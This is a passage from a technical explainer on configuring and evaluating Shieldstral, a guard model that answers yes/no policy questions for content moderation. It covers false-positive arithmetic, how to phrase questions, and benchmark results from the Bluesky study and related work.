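Shieldstral is about ten times as fast as Qwen3Guard 8B and more than twice as fast as the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has a fifth of Shieldstral's parameters. Size therefore explains only part of the difference between Shieldstral and the 8B model. Qwen3Guard's longer output probably explains much of the rest.

But one Qwen3Guard call covers nine categories. An operator who asked Shieldstral nine questions one after another would wait about 132 milliseconds, nearly as long as one call to the larger Qwen3Guard. Sending the questions at the same time would shorten the wait but use more of the server's capacity.

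The times are comparable only within this run. HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 32.8 milliseconds instead of 14.3 when its developers served the same weights with different settings. The times also don't measure how many requests a busy server could handle.

### Long documents and other stated limits

Mistral states on the model card that Shieldstral covers languages and subjects unevenly, that its training data contains wrong labels, and that it is less reliable on very long documents and on disguised or adversarial content.

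The language gaps are clear in Mistral's own results. The effect of wrong training labels is harder to see because the public test sets also contain labelling errors, and a model that learned the same errors would score higher for repeating them.

Long documents are largely untested, since Mistral's benchmarks consist mainly of short prompts and chatbot responses. An operator with long reports or transcripts could split them into passages and ask about each one. This has its own cost in false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless passages, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless document of 20 passages is

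1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

The operator would need a higher threshold for passages than for whole messages. Splitting the document also fails when a violation depends on two distant parts of it, such as when page 9 omits the risk warning that should have followed a recommendation on page 2.

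## Turning a written policy into questions

The rules in Mistral's examples are one sentence each, but large platforms have much longer policies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, a September 2026 study led by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany, counts the words in four of these policies.

| Platform | Total words | Details | Reasons | Label descriptions |
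|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |

The label descriptions name the content the platform looks for, and the details explain how to apply the labels, including the exceptions. The details make up four-fifths of Meta's policy.

Bluesky's policy takes up about 4,000 tokens, at roughly four tokens for every three words, and would easily fit into a request to Shieldstral. Meta's would need about 35,000, slightly more than the 32,000 that Mistral recommends. But a policy that fits may still be too complicated for the model to apply. The training questions are single sentences, and the most specific type that *Shieldstral* describes adds only a target group, as in "Does this content promote violence toward children?" Some training examples pair a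 text that attacks one group with a question about another, which trains the model to check the target group. None of the question types in the technical report includes an exception.

Some rules can't become questions about a single document. Bluesky forbids opening new accounts to get round a ban, for example, but a post doesn't show what other accounts its author has had. The MPI-SWS researchers left Bluesky's spam label out of their tests because it concerns an account's behaviour rather than a post's content.

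But a policy may need fewer questions than it has rules. The researchers divided Bluesky's policy into 177 rules and asked two general-purpose models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had labelled. Forty per cent of the rules were never cited by either model.

### A three-sentence policy

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has this policy for its chatbot:

*The chatbot must not recommend a particular investment. It may repeat a recommendation from the customer's own adviser at the bank. If the customer is under 18, it must not discuss investments at all.*

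The operator could turn this into three questions:

- Does the assistant recommend a particular investment?
- Does the assistant repeat a recommendation from the customer's adviser?
- Does the assistant discuss investments?

The customer's age should come from the bank's records, because the conversation may not mention it. The operator's own software then combines the answers:

flag if (recommends AND NOT repeats adviser) OR (under 18 AND discusses investments)

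The table shows what happens to four replies if the model answers every question correctly.

| Customer | Reply | Recommends? | Repeats adviser? | Discusses? | Result | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Suggests a bond fund | Yes | No | Yes | Flagged | Yes |
| Adult | Repeats the adviser's suggestion of a share fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Yes |
| Adult | Repeats the adviser's suggestion and adds a bond fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | No |
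| Aged 16 | Explains what a bond is | No | No | Yes | Flagged | Yes |

The reply that adds a bond fund gets through even though the model made no mistake. The policy forbids any recommendation that didn't come from the adviser. But each answer covers the whole reply, so the software can establish only that the reply contains a recommendation and repeats something from the adviser. It can't check whether the recommendation is the part that came from the adviser.

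The operator could put the exception into the question instead: "Does the assistant recommend a particular investment other than one the customer's adviser has recommended?" This wording is closer to the policy, but it relies on the model to handle an exception, which its known training questions don't cover.

The exception also depends on a fact that may not be in the document. A customer can write "My adviser told me to buy this fund" even if it isn't true, and Shieldstral can't look it up. The operator could copy the adviser's recommendation into the document, or have ordinary software compare the fund's name with the bank's records.

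Once the model makes mistakes, an exception affects both kinds of error. Suppose that the question about recommendations catches 90 per cent of them. The question about the adviser gets a correct "yes" for 80 per cent of repeated recommendations and a wrong "yes" for 5 per cent of new ones. If the mistakes are independent, the system flags

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of forbidden recommendations

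0.90 × 0.20 = 18 per cent of permitted ones

The exception lets some forbidden recommendations through, and the chatbot still can't repeat nearly one in five of the adviser's suggestions.

It is harder to know where to put the bank's reason for the rule. Knowing that the bank wants customers to get investment advice only from a qualified person would help a human moderator decide whether "Many of our customers like this fund" counts as a recommendation. The operator can put the reason in the Instruct field, but the model may make little use of it, because the instructions in Mistral's generated training data were random and had no bearing on the answer. To find out, the operator would have to compare the scores with and without the reason.

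### One question per rule or one for everything

For a policy with several rules, Mistral says users can ask either a separate question for each rule or one broad question, such as "Is this content unsafe?", with the categories listed in the Instruct field.

The broad question works for an operator who wants to screen for ordinary harms and treat them all the same way, but not for the bank, because recommending a bond fund isn't unsafe in the usual sense.

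It's also unclear whether the list limits the model's answer. In Mistral's practical guide, the instruction lists hate speech, harassment, threats, sexually explicit content and the promotion of illegal activities. The document, a message from someone who loves hiking at weekends, scores 0.002, but almost any guard model would let it through with or without the list. A message that encourages self-harm, which is not on the list, would be a better test. A high score would suggest that the model was using a broader sense of "unsafe" learned in training. This is quite likely, because Mistral's training data pairs all kinds of harmful text with broad questions and the answer "yes". Deleting categories from the prompt during training, as was done for Llama Guard, would discourage this, but Mistral describes no such step.

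Separate questions avoid this problem at the cost of more calls. Six rules need six calls instead of one, which would take about 88 milliseconds in sequence at the speed that HiveTraceLab measured. They also create more opportunities for false alarms. If each question wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable documents, and the mistakes are independent, the share that at least one question flags is

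1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11.4 per cent

The errors are probably not independent, since an odd or angry message may lead to wrong answers on several questions at once. The combined error rate would stay at 2 per cent if the errors on all six questions fell on the same documents, and rise to 12 per cent if no two errors fell on the same document. The rates for the separate questions only give this range, so an operator has to measure the combined rate on real traffic.

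If the mistakes are independent, each question could wrongly flag only about 0.34 per cent of acceptable documents for the total to stay at 2 per cent. The operator would have to raise the thresholds and would therefore miss more violations.

The operator can reduce the number of calls by asking the broad question first, with a low threshold, and asking the six specific questions only about the documents flagged at this stage. If 5 per cent are flagged, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.3 calls per document. The specific questions are not asked about documents that the broad question misses, so rules like the bank's still need a call for every document.

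### Vague, negated and double questions

Several of the yes-or-no questions in Mistral's own guide have the right form but are still hard to answer.

One asks whether a chatbot's response to a distressed user would "fail to provide appropriate crisis resources or give harmful advice". Mistral presumably means that either fault should get a "yes". But "fail to" can also apply to both halves, so that the question is whether the response failed to do either thing. The two readings give different answers whenever the advice is harmful:

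| Helpline number? | Harmful advice? | Either fault counts | "Fail to" covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |

Mistral's example has a helpline number and no harmful advice, so the right answer is "no" on both readings, and it's impossible to tell from the low score of 0.018 which one the model used. Even on the intended reading, an operator couldn't tell from a high score whether to add a helpline number or withdraw the advice. Asking about the helpline number and the advice in separate questions would solve both problems.

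The question also makes sense only when the user is in distress. A recipe for lentil soup doesn't provide crisis resources either, so a literal reader would answer "yes". Mistral states in its instruction that the user is in distress, so the operator has to confirm this before sending the conversation, perhaps by first asking Shieldstral about the user's messages.

Another question is whether content would "make unverified medical claims or recommend treatments without evidence". This double question does less harm because an operator would probably treat both faults the same way. The word "unverified" is a bigger problem because the model has no medical database and can only judge whether a claim sounds wrong. It may catch the claim that bleach cures COVID-19 but miss a plausible false claim about a new drug.

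The scary-story example, which scored 0.531, asks "could the result of the prompt language or themes inappropriate", which is missing a verb, presumably "contain". "Could" is also vague, because almost any prompt could lead to something unsuitable for children. The middling score may reflect the unclear question as much as a borderline request. "Does this prompt ask for a story that would frighten a child under 10?" would be clearer.

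Negation is hard to avoid when a policy requires something, such as a risk warning. The operator could ask "Does this reply omit a risk warning?", but *Shieldstral* describes reversed questions only in the image data. For text, it's probably safer to ask "Does this reply include a risk warning?" and flag replies with low scores. The operator then has to keep track of which questions indicate a violation when the score is low.

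### Four thousand Bluesky posts

The MPI-SWS benchmark tests what happens when a model has to apply a platform's real policy to real posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* uses 4,000 posts with text, images or both, in four sets of 1,000:

- random posts from Bluesky's public stream
- posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels
- unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones
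- posts by verified organisations such as news outlets and universities

Two of the researchers judged each post by Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They found 2.7 per cent of the random posts unsafe, 83.7 per cent of the labelled ones, 34.6 per cent of the similar ones and none of the organisations' posts.

The researchers gave general-purpose models different amounts of Bluesky's policy. With only the label descriptions, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding the policy's details roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. For example, the details on the "rude" label allow swearing as exaggeration or excitement if it doesn't attack a person or group, an exception that a short question such as "Is this post rude?" leaves out.

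For Shieldstral, the researchers put the full policy in the Instruct field and made ten calls per post, one for each of the nine labels and one for "other unsafe" content. If no score was above the default threshold of 0.5, the post counted as safe. Otherwise it received the label with the highest score. The table gives, in per cent, the results for the random posts and the share of the organisations' posts that each model wrongly flagged.

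| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55 | 67 | 60 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 | 42 | 67 | 52 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 | 83 | 44 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22 | 88 | 35 | 1.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 with Bluesky's policy | 16 | 50 | 24 | 4.5 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100 | 12 | 22 | 0 |
| Shieldstral | 7 | 96 | 13 | 7.3 |

Shieldstral found nearly all the unsafe posts but flagged 34.2 per cent of the random posts. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 988 scored posts, 24 of them unsafe. Shieldstral would then have flagged 338 posts, 23 of them correctly, for a false-positive rate of about 33 per cent. The recall figure is uncertain because each unsafe post changes it by about four percentage points. The false-positive rate is much more certain because it is calculated from more than 900 safe posts.

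On the posts that Bluesky had labelled, Shieldstral's F1 was 91 per cent, about the same as the best models', but a model that flagged every post in that set would also score 91. On the similar but unlabelled posts, Shieldstral scored 67 and Mistral Small 75.

The researchers describe Mistral Small 3.2 as Shieldstral's base model, but it has 24 billion parameters and Shieldstral comes from the much smaller Ministral 3. The comparison shows that a general-purpose model from the same company can follow Bluesky's policy better than Shieldstral, though it uses much more computation. It doesn't show that safety training made the model worse.

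Asking ten questions probably explains part of the high false-positive rate. If the mistakes were independent, an average false-positive rate of 3.9 per cent per question would produce the total of 33 per cent. The "other unsafe" label may be especially prone to false alarms. A general-purpose model that chooses one label from the full list can reserve it for cases when no other label fits, but Shieldstral answers each question without access to its other answers. The study gives no breakdown by label that could confirm this.

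The set-up also differed from Mistral's recommended use. A 3,000-word policy is much longer than the sentence or two in Mistral's example instructions, and the researchers didn't adjust the thresholds. Short instructions and a separate threshold for each question might have given much better results. The benchmark is strong evidence against pasting a whole policy into the Instruct field and keeping the default settings, but weaker evidence about what a careful operator could achieve.

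### When violations are rare

Shieldstral's F1 was 13 per cent on random Bluesky posts and 91.3 per cent on Mistral's adaptability benchmark. Much of the gap comes from the mix of safe and unsafe posts. With equal numbers of each, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given an F1 of about 84 per cent on Bluesky.

If π is the share of posts that break the rules, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

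precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Suppose that a guard model has a recall of 85 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, which would be respectable on most benchmarks. With 2.7 per cent of posts unsafe, as in the random set, its precision is

0.027 × 0.85 / (0.027 × 0.85 + 0.973 × 0.05) ≈ 32 per cent

Out of 1,000 posts, it would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag about 49. The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. At that volume, it would wrongly flag about 180,000 posts a day, more than a team of moderators could check.

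For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 2.4 per cent. If there are ten questions and their mistakes are independent, each question could wrongly flag only 0.24 per cent of safe posts. Shieldstral's recall of 96 per cent leaves some room to raise the thresholds, but its false-positive rate would have to fall to about a fourteenth of the measured level. Nobody has published the scores that would show how much recall would be lost.

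The right balance depends on what happens to flagged posts. A precision of 32 per cent may be acceptable if flagged posts only go to a moderator, but much less so if the system deletes them.

### Policies with dozens of rules

Three other 2026 studies tested how well models handle policies with many rules. Their results are relevant to choosing between one call per rule and one call for a whole list, but none of the studies included Shieldstral, so they don't show how well it would do.

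A model may not rely closely on the list of rules in its prompt. In *LPG* (Latent Policy Guardrail), Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a policy and removed only the broken rules from the prompt, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, gave that verdict in 64 per cent of cases, and its reasoning version in 82 per cent. The guard model DynaGuard 8B did so in only 36 per cent, which suggests that it often flagged conversations for breaking rules that were no longer in the prompt.

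The order of the rules also affected accuracy, though it shouldn't have. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent when Li and colleagues rearranged the list. A single policy question avoids this problem, which is an argument for asking about one rule at a time. A category list in Shieldstral's Instruct field could have both weaknesses.

SafePyramid, the benchmark of long conversations and policies with many rules, also compares the two approaches directly. Zhang and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models and five guard models, some of which read the whole policy at once while others judged one rule at a time. The benchmark's policies average 16 rules at the easiest level, 29 at the level with exceptions and conditions, and 33 at the level with invented concepts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model found exactly the right set.

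| Model | Rules per call | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | One | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | All | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | One | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| DynaGuard 8B | One | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Splitting the policy made little difference to gpt-oss-safeguard when the rules were independent, but helped a great deal when they had exceptions and conditions. However, the benchmark's makers had already organised the relevant parts of the policy for each rule, which a Shieldstral operator would have to do themselves. DynaGuard's results also show that asking about one rule at a time isn't enough if the model can't judge the rules reliably.

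These low scores partly reflect how errors add up. A model that judges each of 16 rules correctly 94 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all 16 right in only

0.94¹⁶ ≈ 37 per cent

of cases. An operator who only wants to know whether to block a message doesn't need the exact set, but one who has to tell users which rules they broke does.

In some basic errors, models matched words in a rule with words in the conversation without checking who said them or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. In others, they applied an exception just because one phrase resembled its condition. In the bank's case, a model could make the same mistake when a customer merely mentions an adviser.

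Guard models can still perform well when policies are long. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to judge requests and the recorded actions of AI agents under policies of 1 to 100 rules. Their 8-billion-parameter model gave the right overall verdict in 89.5 per cent of tests and found the exact set of broken rules in 77.1 per cent. For policies of 51 to 100 rules, the figures were 88.4 and 77.2 per cent.

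This test is easier than SafePyramid because half of its examples break no rule. A model that always predicted no violations would get the exact set of broken rules right half the time, whereas SafePyramid's easiest cases break 5.5 rules on average. The AdaGuard models had also trained on similar examples. On DynaGuard's own test set, where they lacked this advantage, the 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard model was 76.8 per cent accurate, behind DynaGuard's 80.1.

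Of the models tested in the same study, Jev has the design closest to Shieldstral's. It returns a separate probability for each rule, and Feng and colleagues counted a rule as broken if its probability was at least 0.5. Jev's overall verdict was right in 82.4 per cent of the AdaGuard tests, but only 39.7 per cent of the individual rules it flagged were really broken. Asking about each rule separately may partly explain the low figure, but GPT-5.2, which gave one answer for the whole policy, reached only 44.2 per cent. On DynaGuard's test set, 86.8 per cent of Jev's flagged rules were correct. A threshold of 0.5 can evidently work well for one set of rules and badly for another, so an operator shouldn't assume that it suits a new set of questions.

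### What the operator takes on

The developer of a fixed-taxonomy model writes the definitions, collects the examples and chooses what to cover, but with Shieldstral the operator does much of this work.

In the MPI-SWS study, two people who had already agreed on detailed guidelines still disagreed about 31 of the 1,000 random posts, more than the number that turned out to be unsafe. Discussion settled 21 of these cases and led to clearer guidelines. Before running the model, an operator could do the same by having two people answer a draft question on a few hundred documents. If they often disagree, the question needs more work, and the operator can't rely on the model's scores to settle what the policy means.

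Each question then needs its own test set. For the bank's rule, the set should contain forbidden recommendations, permitted ones from an adviser, plain explanations of how an investment works, and abusive messages that have nothing to do with investments. Showing that a question rarely raises false alarms takes many documents. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.34 per cent, the operator would need to test about 880 acceptable documents and get no false alarms.

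Violations can be harder to find. If 2.7 per cent of posts are unsafe, as on Bluesky, an operator would have to read about 3,700 random posts to find 100 unsafe ones. The MPI-SWS researchers found them much faster by searching for posts similar to known violations, and more than a third of the results were unsafe. An operator can measure recall on these results but needs random posts to estimate precision, because the search returns a higher share of unsafe posts than a random sample would.

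A small edit to a question can change many verdicts, so operators should record each version of the question, instruction and threshold, and repeat the tests after every change. They should also record the model version. Mistral gives instructions for compressing the weights to save memory, and a compressed copy may give slightly different scores. Self-hosting helps because the model stays the same until the operator replaces it.

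Shieldstral has no default policy. If someone accidentally deletes the question about threats, the other questions still return normal scores, and threats can get through without any error message.
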